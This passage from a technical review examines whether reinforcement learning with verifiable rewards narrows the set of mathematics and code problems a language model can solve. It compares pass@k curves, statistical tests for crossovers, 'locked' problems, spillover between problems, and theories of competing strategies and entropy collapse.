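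### Problems lost and problems gained

A falling average score can hide new abilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* raises this objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that many samples from a varied but weaker model can beat many samples from a narrower one, even if RL has taught the narrower model something new. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models problem by problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed, and sorted the problems by whether they were solved by both models, only the trained model (gained), only the starting model (lost), or neither.

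| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

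Most of these models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each code, science, logic, language or factual question. OLMo made 256 attempts per problem.

Every model lost more problems than it gained. The second ProRL model, whose developers used unusually long training to keep it exploring, lost 7% of the problems its starting model could solve, and 2% of the problems it solved were new. The Phi model gained 16 problems and lost 23, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

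Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers often check only final answers, and that with so many attempts, a few wrongly accepted answers can affect the results. The trained model may therefore have lost some mathematics problems only because it no longer makes lucky guesses. But the first ProRL model also lost 37 problems and gained 16 across three code benchmarks, where such guesses are rare.

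The gains are evidence against a strict reading of the claim that the base model limits what its trained version can do. Of the second ProRL model's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could perform each step of these puzzles but rarely all of them in one attempt, or that RLVR taught the required answer format. They had already adapted their answer checker to accept the starting model's formats, so the simplest formatting differences should not explain the gains.

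On another Reasoning Gym task, counting animals' legs, the first ProRL model was more consistent than its starting model but had a lower ceiling. With one attempt, the trained model solved 28% of the puzzles and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. The trained model's score barely rose with more attempts, so it must have solved some puzzles nearly every time and the rest almost never. On the puzzles it solved at least once, its success rate averaged about 93%.

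Wu and colleagues also compared SFT with RLVR, using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same mathematics problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the RLVR model, trained with the DAPO algorithm, solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the starting model solved 63% of the problems, the SFT model 67% and the RLVR model 55%, although RLVR did better than SFT on a single attempt. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation and shows that further training need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

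### What "beyond the base model" can mean

A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so RLVR can only make a rare correct answer common enough to appear. Whether a solution counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts a study allows. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and the trained model solves it half the time, the base model has a 10% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 98% chance within 4,096. The same improvement would usually count as a new ability in a study with 100 attempts and as better sampling of an existing one in a study with 4,096.

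Wu and colleagues count a problem as within a model's reach if the model's probability of solving it is above a threshold, and they report the number of attempts with each result. If a base model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its success rate on that problem is probably below about 3/8,192, or one in 2,700. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also set top-p at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so a solution that needs an excluded token cannot appear at that setting, however many attempts the model gets.

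## Which reversals survive a statistical test

Researchers usually find a crossover by plotting two pass@k curves and seeing where they meet. Beyond that point, the gap is often only a few percentage points on a few hundred problems, so chance could explain some crossovers. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) developed a statistical test for crossovers, applied it to public RLVR models, and examined which problems cause the loss at large k.

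### Testing the difference between two curves

Separate error bars around the two curves can hide a real difference because they don't account for both models attempting the same problems. Suppose a base model solves 920 of 1,000 problems within 128 attempts and the trained model solves 900. Each solve rate has a 95% error bar of almost two percentage points either way, so the bars overlap. But if the trained model solved nothing that the base model missed, it lost 20 problems and gained none, which would almost never happen by chance.

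A crossover also requires the trained model to be ahead at some number of attempts, k, and behind at a larger number. Checking whether it falls behind at any of 128 values of k gives many chances to find a deficit by accident. Correcting for 128 separate tests is too strict, though, because the estimates at k = 60 and k = 61 come from the same answers and are almost identical.

Yang therefore tests the difference curve:

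D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

The estimate of D(k) is the average, over problems, of the difference between the two models' unbiased pass@k estimates. To find out how far this curve could move by chance, a program multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number and adds up the results. It uses the same random number for a problem at every k, so neighbouring values of k move together as they do in the real data. After 4,000 repetitions, the program can draw a simultaneous confidence band, which contains the whole true curve about 95% of the time:

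estimate of D(k) ± c × its standard error

For a single value of k, c would be 1.96. In one comparison below, which covers 128 values of k, c was 2.55. Correcting for 128 separate tests would have required a c of about 3.5.

Yang counts a crossover as supported if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k. The p-values below come from a second, one-sided test, which checks only whether the trained model falls behind at any k.

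### Nine public models at ordinary token limits

The first round compared nine public RLVR models with their base models on 1,000 mathematics problems. Half came from MATH500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine. Each model made 128 or 256 attempts per problem, with a maximum answer length that ranged from 3,000 to 16,000 tokens.

The estimated difference fell below zero for six of the nine models, but only one, SimpleRL-Zoo 7B, met the criterion for a supported crossover. It was 14.5 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 and 2.5 points behind at k = 128. The band around this difference lay below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a point.

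Testing several models raises the chance that at least one will pass by accident. Yang used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value in a group of four tests to be below 0.0125, and below 0.01 in a group of five. SimpleRL-Zoo 7B had a p-value of 0.017 in a group of four. DeepScaleR came next at 0.029 in a group of five, so no model passed. On 500 fresh problems, DeepScaleR's curve stayed above zero up to 64 attempts, the most tested.

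Four of the six visible crossings came from SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The new test does not cover most of their curves, because MATH500 is the only one of their mathematics benchmarks that it includes. On Minerva, which it omits, their 32B base model led by about 24 problems out of 272. That gap exceeds 2.5 standard errors unless the two models disagreed on more than about 90 problems, so it could well pass the same test.

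### More problems or more samples

A nonsignificant result is weak evidence against a crossover when the test has little chance of detecting one. Yang simulated data from models fitted to the real results. If ProRL's true curve matched its fitted one, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would detect the loss only 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 8,000 problems.

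Extra attempts at each problem reduce only the sampling noise within problems, while extra problems also reduce the uncertainty from variation between problems. For DeepScaleR, about a million answers could cover 4,000 problems with 128 attempts from each model, or 1,000 problems with 512 attempts from each. At a significance level of 0.01, the first design detects the loss 88% of the time and the second 49%.

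When k equals the number of attempts made, the estimated difference is the number of problems that only the trained model solved, minus the number that only the base model solved, divided by the total number of problems. The result therefore depends on a few dozen problems, however many times the models attempt each one.

Small benchmarks can make even simpler comparisons unreliable. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ranked models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and the order was still unstable after 80 attempts at each problem. They treat a gap between models as meaningful when the models' separate intervals do not overlap. They use this rule to judge which model is better on average, so it would miss the 20-problem loss in the example above, and it does not test for a change of sign along a curve.

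### How the token limit changes the verdict

An answer that reaches the token limit before giving a result counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less orderly answers than their RLVR-trained versions, so a tight limit penalises them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. Differences are in percentage points.

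| Token limit | Base answers that hit the limit | DeepScaleR answers that hit the limit | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at the largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible from k = 27, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Visible from k = 15, supported |

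More than half of DeepScaleR's advantage at k = 1 disappeared when the limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The 8,000-token limit had also hidden the crossover by lowering the base model's scores at every k.

A token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On 542 programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model at k = 1, and neither showed a statistically supported crossover up to k = 64. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did significantly worse than the base model at every k. At least 61% of the trained models' answers hit that limit, compared with 50% of the base model's.

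Raising the token limit from 8,000 to 32,000 did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B, which failed to finish 78% of its answers at the lower limit and 77% at the higher one. Its pass@1 stayed at 4.3%. The limit matters much less for the larger SimpleRL-Zoo models built on Qwen2.5, whose base models hit it in fewer than 2% of attempts.

### Two crossovers on 1,060 new problems

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and fixed the analysis plan in advance. Four trained models and their two base models each made 128 attempts at every problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The two right-hand columns show the number of problems that one model in a pair solved at least once and the other never solved.

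| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Supported crossover | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No | 22 | 21 |

Both 1.5B models start above their base model but fall below it as the number of attempts k grows, and both reversals remain significant after correction for multiple tests. DeepScaleR's band is above zero up to k = 10 and below zero from k = 61, so it first falls behind its base model between 11 and 61 attempts. For ProRL the range is 12 to 63. In both cases the loss at large k is much smaller than the gain on a single attempt.

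Neither 7B model shows a statistically supported loss. The comparison includes only two models of each size, all trained differently, so it cannot show that size is the reason. A crossover could also still appear with more attempts. When Wu and colleagues gave the same two 7B models up to thousands of attempts per problem on a different problem set, both lost more problems than they gained.

The size of DeepScaleR's loss is uncertain because 7.8% of the base model's answers were still cut off at the length limit, compared with 0.7% of DeepScaleR's. If a quarter of the base model's cut-off answers that were marked wrong had been correct when finished, DeepScaleR's deficit at k = 128 would have been 10.9 points instead of 2.0. On the 647 problems where both models rarely hit the limit, the deficit was 0.9 points. Both results support the crossover itself.

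### Equal starting points, different outcomes

The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. A common explanation for crossovers, that RLVR makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder, does not fully explain this difference, because it implies that problems with the same initial success rate should end with about the same one.

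Such differences could come from sampling noise, so Yang split the attempts in half. ProRL solved the first problem 53 out of 64 times in one half and 52 out of 64 in the other, and never solved the second. If a single curve fit the results, about 5% of them should fall outside the range that sampling noise would produce. Across all 1,060 problems, 38% of ProRL's did. The split-half test rejected a single curve in all 20 comparisons, which included programming problems and SFT.

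Yang therefore describes RLVR as a Markov kernel, which gives a distribution of possible final success rates for each starting rate, whereas a function would give just one. Spreading out the success rates lowers pass@k even if their average stays the same. For example, if training moves two problems from success rates of 1% each to 2% and 0.01%, the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 51%.

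To measure this effect, Yang replaced each distribution in the fitted kernel with its average. ProRL's crossover disappeared, and its estimated difference at k = 128 moved from −2.1 points to +0.6. DeepScaleR's crossover moved from 23 to 51 attempts, and its deficit shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5. Unequal outcomes at the same starting difficulty account for all of ProRL's loss at high k and most of DeepScaleR's. The rest of DeepScaleR's loss comes from a slight average decline on the hardest problems.

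ProRL's training had mixed effects on problems the base model rarely solved. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, ProRL never solved 12. On the other 15, its success rate was typically seven times the base model's. A single curve fitted to ProRL's results would miss this split and suggest that training lowered success on every problem the base model solved less than 4.3% of the time.

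### Problems that settle on a wrong answer

The late loss comes from problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. Yang calls these problems "locked". Each 1.5B model had 33 locked problems among the 1,060 new ones, or 3.1%. In the other comparisons with a visible crossover, the share was around 2%.

Some of these problems are locked only by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of another 128, even if its weights don't change. ProRL's 12 failures out of 27 (44%) are close to that rate. Chance should also produce about as many gains as losses, so DeepScaleR's net loss of 21 problems is a better measure of the effect of training than its 33 losses.

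Removing the locked problems, which only the base model solved, removes every crossover. At k = 128 this is guaranteed, because the trained model cannot be behind once those problems are gone. A fairer check removes the 33 hardest problems that the base model solved, regardless of how the trained model did on them. DeepScaleR's deficit then shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.3 and is no longer statistically supported, while ProRL's shrinks from 2.1 to 0.8 and is still supported. This is consistent with a small number of hard problems causing most of the loss.

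Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence of locking. In the earlier test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, ProRL had 22 locked problems, which the base model had solved between 1 and 18 times in 256 attempts. Yang sampled 4,096 more answers per problem from ProRL, half of them without the top-p restriction. ProRL still failed to solve 13 of the problems.

On DeepScaleR's 33 locked problems, 99% of its answers ended normally with a result, and a second check of all 4,224 found no correct answer that the grader had missed. Training had made the model more consistently wrong on these problems. On a typical one, about half of the answers gave the same wrong result, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems that DeepScaleR still solved. In nearly half of the cases where the base model's most common answer was also wrong, DeepScaleR's most common answer was the same.

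One locked problem asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within a certain distance of a corner. The correct volume is 179/250. Each corner region has a volume of 9/250, and subtracting all eight gives 89/125, which is too low because neighbouring regions overlap slightly along the cube's twelve edges. The base model accounted for the overlap in its one correct answer. DeepScaleR gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In some of these, it mentioned the overlap but then concluded that the regions do not meet.

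In a new round of sampling, the base model produced complete correct solutions to nine of ProRL's 22 locked problems. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of each of these solutions and had it continue 32 times, to see whether it could then solve the problem.

| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 |
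| 4,096 | 44 of 256 |

The median solution was 5,813 tokens long, so a 4,096-token opening covers most of it. Even with an opening that long, 32 of the 44 successes came from a single problem, and five problems had none. A correct opening was usually not enough for ProRL to reach the right answer. Yang reports these continuations only for ProRL, so it is unclear how often the base model would have succeeded from the same points.

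The grading covers only final answers, so Wen and colleagues' objection applies here too. The base model may have reached some of its rare correct answers through faulty reasoning, and losing those would not be a loss of ability.

### GRPO and SFT measured to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in data, training method and training length at once, so Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for a controlled comparison. Four used GRPO on 8,000 problems for 100 updates, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers and, in one run, a KL penalty one-tenth as strong. The fifth used SFT on the 1,405 of those problems that had reference solutions.

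The test set had 3,000 new problems. Every model made 256 attempts at each, then 4,096 fresh attempts at the 700 hardest. The analysis treated the other 2,300 as certain to be solved at larger k, because every model had already solved each of them at least nine times.

| Training | First k at which it trails the base model | Difference at k = 4,096, in points | The same difference in problems | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
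|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 | −10 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 | −17 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 | −16 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker KL penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −14 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| SFT | Never | +0.80 | +24 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

All four GRPO models fall behind the base model near k = 200 and are still behind at k = 4,096. With groups of 8, GRPO gained 23 points at k = 1 and lost about half a point at k = 4,096. This is the only run with a statistically supported crossover, and it first falls behind somewhere between 95 and 791 attempts. By k = 4,096, the band around its difference from the base model includes zero again. The four results are not independent, because all four models share a starting point and are compared with the same sample of base-model answers.

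SFT gained less at k = 1, about 12 points, but stayed significantly ahead of the base model at every k. Wu and colleagues' SFT model also kept its range, while their RLVR model did not. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, though, because SFT learned from reference solutions and GRPO learned only from the model's own attempts. The runs were also short, with 17 to 30 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL.

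GRPO also made the answers far less varied. On the earlier 1,000 problems, the base model gave 18 different final answers per problem over 256 attempts, and the most common one made up 51% of the total on average. After GRPO, the model gave about four different answers, and the most common one made up 83 to 85%. After SFT, it gave between eight and nine, and the most common one made up 69%.

On one probability problem, the correct solution uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, but the most common mistake is to assume a normal distribution. The base model found the correct bound once in 256 attempts, and the SFT model found it 39 times. None of the GRPO models found it, and each gave the normal-distribution answer more than 80% of the time.

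### Does every gain have a cost?

Liu (2026) goes further than these results in a theoretical reply, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, arguing that raising pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. In this theory, a model chooses among solution strategies, and training changes how often it uses each one. Using one strategy more means using another less. If each strategy solves some problems that no other can, the success rate falls on the problems that need the less-used strategy. The pass@k curves must cross if this drop reaches the hardest problems.

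The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. Liu shows that the conclusion can fail when one strategy works nearly as well as the specialised strategies do on their own problems. The theory also assumes that training does not change how well a model carries out each strategy on each problem. The 7B results fit the theory but do not confirm it. AceReason failed 14 problems that its base model had solved, yet its curve did not cross the base model's within 128 attempts.

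Liu re-reads a published curve for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH as evidence. GRPO's advantage was 14.9 points at k = 1, 3.0 at k = 64 and −0.8 at k = 256. The reading includes no confidence band, so by Yang's standard this is only a visible crossing. On MATH500, the curves did not cross by k = 256, and Liu notes that any loss there would lie beyond the measured range.

### Why 256 attempts cannot settle what happens at 4,096

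Results from 256 attempts contain little information about pass@k at much larger k. Suppose a model solves one problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and another once in 100,000. In 256 attempts, it has a 77% chance of never solving the first and a 99.7% chance of never solving the second, so the two will most likely look the same. In 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second. Pass@k at large k depends on how many problems of each kind there are, and no statistical model can determine that from attempts that all failed.

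Yang tested this by recording predictions based on the 256-attempt data before drawing the 4,096 attempts. The predictions placed the GRPO crossovers between 196 and 321 attempts, close to the observed 178 to 234. The predictions for k = 4,096 were of little use because their 90% intervals were about six points wide, roughly ten times the size of the effects. The central predictions put GRPO with groups of 4 ahead of the base model by 1.2 points and SFT behind the base model by 0.3, and both had the wrong sign.

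## How training loses rare correct solutions

At the exact optimum for right-or-wrong rewards, the model's chance of solving any solvable problem would not fall, so Yang's locked problems would not exist. Explanations for them start from the fact that real training samples only a few answers per problem and uses the same parameters for all problems.

### One update on a rarely solved problem

If the model solves a training problem with probability w = 0.01 and GRPO samples a group of G = 8 answers, the chance that none is correct is (1 − w)^G, or 92%. All eight answers then earn a reward of 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is also 0, so every answer has an advantage of 0 and the rewards for this problem contribute no gradient to the update.

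In another 7.5% of groups, or about one in 13, exactly one answer is correct. The average reward is then 1/8 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. This pushes the model strongly toward the correct answer, but it happens rarely.

How much this matters depends on the length of training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, went through their training problems 20 times with eight answers each, or 160 answers per problem. If w stayed the same throughout, the chances of seeing no correct answer would be:

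| w | In one group of 8 | In all 160 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.03% |
| 0.10 | 43% | Almost zero |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) stresses that an all-wrong group doesn't reward the wrong answers. So w would stay the same until a correct answer appeared, unless updates on other problems lowered it.

### Spillover from other problems

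Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe this spillover with an approximation for small updates. When training updates the model on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of an answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by about:

η × A(x, y) × K

Here η is the learning rate, A(x, y) is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients. K is positive if the parameter changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely, and negative if they make y′ less likely.

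Nguyen and colleagues saved four base-model answers to each training prompt and tracked their probabilities during RLVR. The correct answers became less likely, and each update changed the saved answers' probabilities more than the last. Changes beyond the clipping limit grew for the saved answers but not for those in the current batch. Larger drops in the probability of correct answers between two checkpoints tended to accompany larger drops in pass@128.

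That correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because both quantities change during training. A model that learns to word the same solution differently also gives the old wording a lower probability, with no loss of ability.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a clearer sign of spillover. They counted the different final answers that GRPO had sampled so far for each training problem, and compared this with the count from an equal number of samples from the unchanged base model. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO's answers became less varied than the base model's even on problems with no correct answer yet. The rewards gave GRPO no signal on those problems, so its answers would have stayed as varied as the base model's if training on other problems had not affected them.

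The loss of variety had therefore spread from solved problems to unsolved ones. The comparison is imperfect because GRPO and the base model left somewhat different problems unsolved. Even so, the narrowing did limit GRPO, which solved new training problems faster than the base model at first but ended up solving fewer with the same number of samples.

To find the source of the damage, Yuan and colleagues sorted problems by how many of eight sampled answers were correct and trained a separate model on each group. Training only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers could lower it, with larger declines at higher success rates.

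This experiment used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group average. Training made all eight answers in a group less likely when all were wrong, and more likely when all were correct. GRPO does neither, so its loss of correct solutions must come from training on groups with mixed results. Still, the experiment shows that further training on solved problems can reduce success on other problems.

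In the ordinary runs, most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed 256 times on a larger number that the base model had solved.

### Problems at the edge of the base model's reach

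Zhou combines the missing signal and the spillover in a two-mode model. A problem has one family of correct answers, with total probability w, and one family of wrong answers with the rest. Training eventually commits to the correct family if w is at or above some threshold, and to the wrong family if w is below it. The change in pass@k is then:

w at or above the threshold: +(1 − w)^k

w below the threshold: −[1 − (1 − w)^k]

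With w = 0.3, committing to the correct family raises pass@1 by 70 points and barely changes pass@256. Committing to the wrong family with w = 0.01 lowers pass@1 by one point and pass@256 by 92 points. A training run that does both can therefore greatly improve pass@1 while reducing pass@256. Zhou assumes the threshold rather than deriving it from GRPO.

The model predicts that losses at large k will fall mainly on problems the base model solves rarely but not never. To check this, Zhou divides problems into four classes by the base model's success rate on one attempt:

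| Class | Base model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Solved easily | Above 0.6 |
| Reachable | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Boundary | About 0.002 to 0.1 |
| Out of reach | Below about 0.002 |

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, using three random seeds, and examined 3,000 held-out problems. Zhou classified the problems using a separate set of base-model samples, so the same lucky samples could not both place a problem in the boundary class and inflate the base model's score on it. On boundary problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on average.

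The size of the loss is uncertain. One table lists 654 boundary problems that the base model solved and the GRPO model did not. Another lists only 201 such losses across all four problem classes, so the tables contradict each other if they cover the same 3,000 problems. On the Omni-MATH test set, average pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% after GRPO. That gap is about one standard deviation between training runs, and three runs are too few to establish an overall loss that small. Liu's re-reading of a published curve used these results.

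Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples eight answers to each training problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If none is, a KL penalty replaces the GRPO loss and keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. The penalty applies to about 70% of problems. The test is noisy, so a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time (w = 0.01) still gets ordinary training about 8% of the time.

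Over the three seeds, anchoring raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test set from GRPO's 25.1% to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. Zhou also compared it with simpler alternatives, in single runs:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 updates | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| GRPO, stopped at 300 updates | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
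| Bonus for higher entropy | 22.9 | 70.8 | −13 |
| Protecting a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Leaving out the protected problems | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Per-problem anchoring | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

Anchoring these problems raised pass@256 by nearly three points compared with leaving them out. This is what we would expect if updates on other problems were pulling the model away from rare correct solutions and the anchor pulled it back. If missing signal were the only cause, anchoring should have added almost nothing, because most groups on these problems contain no correct answer and GRPO gets little signal from them either way.

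Stopping early gave the same pass@1 as the full run and kept more of pass@256, in line with Yuan and colleagues' results. Applying a KL penalty to every problem is less certain to help, since Yue and colleagues found that a weak one lowered pass@128. The penalty also has to start early, because it measures drift on the trained model's own answers and cannot bring back a solution that the model has stopped producing.

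### Strategies that compete for probability

Although spillover could in principle help other problems as much as it hurts them, Liu's theory of competing strategies sets out when it must hurt some. In this theory, a model has a fixed list of strategies and uses them in the same proportions on every problem. Training multiplies each strategy's share by exp(τf), where f is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ grows with training, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. The share of a strategy with low average success shrinks, even if a few problems can't be solved without it.

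Suppose strategy A always solves the same 80% of the problems and never the other 20%, while strategy B does the opposite. Before training, the model uses each strategy half the time.

| Share of A | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Moving from equal use of A and B to 99% A raises pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.79 but lowers pass@10 from about 1.00 to 0.82. With three or more attempts per problem, the original model solves more problems. The trained model is far more consistent because it solves the problems that need A on nearly every attempt and those that need B on almost none.

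The loss in pass@10 can also be small. At 75% A, the model gets about half of the gain in pass@1 and loses only one point of pass@10. This is the highest pass@1 possible if no problem may lose more than half of its original success rate. Liu calculates such limits in general and calls the results a frontier. Zhou's anchoring improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over plain GRPO, so in Liu's terms plain GRPO was not on the frontier.

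A crossover is certain if every strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, and if the problems with the lowest initial success rate can be solved only by strategies with below-average success.

No crossover occurs if one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem. A crossover also doesn't occur if a strong strategy can also solve the hardest problems, although success rates on other problems may still fall. If each problem had its own mix of strategies, exact training would never lower the success rate on any problem.

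That last case shows the theory's most doubtful simplification, which is that a model chooses its method without regard to the problem. A language model reads the problem first. In the example, a model that learned to recognise B's problems could use B for those and A for the rest, and reach a pass@1 of 1.00 with no loss at any k. How much real models lose depends partly on how well they learn to make this choice.

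Liu also concludes that reinforcement can only move a model along the frontier, not expand the range of problems it can solve. The fixed list of strategies guarantees this result, because the model cannot acquire a new strategy or get better at an existing one. The result is therefore not evidence against new abilities in real models, such as the newly solved problems that Wu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues counted.

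Nguyen and colleagues observed a real case of competing strategies in Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. At first, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. During RLVR the models gradually stopped using code, even on Minerva, where pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1% for the 1.5B model and from 66.9% to 60.7% for the 7B model. This may help explain why Minerva shows some of the clearest losses in other studies of Qwen models.

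### Falling entropy and sudden collapse

Another group of explanations starts from the spread of the model's probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops steeply early in training unless developers intervene, and that performance follows it:

R = −a e^H + b

R is performance on the test tasks, H is the model's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. As H approaches zero, R approaches b − a, so a model with entropy H can improve R by at most a(e^H − 1). Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to a covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score. Updates mostly raise the scores of tokens that the model already favours, which concentrates its probabilities further.

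The law describes a limit on ordinary performance, so it does not predict where pass@k curves cross. Entropy over tokens can also be a misleading measure of whether a model has lost strategies. In one of Liu's simulations, entropy over strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while entropy over tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27, because the model wrote its remaining strategies in more varied ways. Still, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a more severe fall in entropy to worse calibration.

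Training can keep reducing the variety of a model's answers even after the model solves every training problem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a small transformer trained with a basic policy-gradient method to find paths through a graph. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy. The method rewarded every correct path without subtracting a group average. GRPO does subtract one, so it stops learning from a problem once all the sampled answers are correct.

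*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies a more drastic failure, in which accuracy itself drops abruptly late in training. The failure occurred with GRPO, two related algorithms and two versions of GRPO with a divergence penalty, in both Qwen and Phi models. The paper counts two answers as using the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both respond alike to updates on other answers. For correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, the resulting groups largely matched methods a person would recognise.

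The explanation rests on two theorems. The first is that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, training concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. The second is that accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies across the test set, so continued concentration must eventually make accuracy collapse. This second step is weaker because a model with one reliable method for each problem would score perfectly. The lower bound on the number of strategies also contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no definite point at which accuracy must fail.

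The experiments give the idea some support. Huang and colleagues built a warning index that rises when the gradients of a group's answers align, and it crossed its alarm threshold before accuracy fell. They also trained models with four suggested methods per problem and a penalty that kept any one method from outgrowing the rest. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with both changes, compared with 43.3% with either the suggestions alone or plain GRPO. The test has 30 problems, so the gap is about four problems.

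### Which account fits the measured losses

Benchmark problems are normally outside the training set, as Zhou's 3,000 were. GRPO never sampled answers to them during training, so the 92% calculation can't directly explain why a model stops solving them. It does explain why training seldom helps the model solve similar problems in the training set. The losses on test problems must happen because updates on training problems change parameters the model uses for both.

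Yang's split-half tests also contradict Zhou's threshold, which implies that problems with the same initial success rate end up with similar success rates after training. Competing strategies can explain the unequal outcomes if equally hard problems need different methods and training favoured only some of them.

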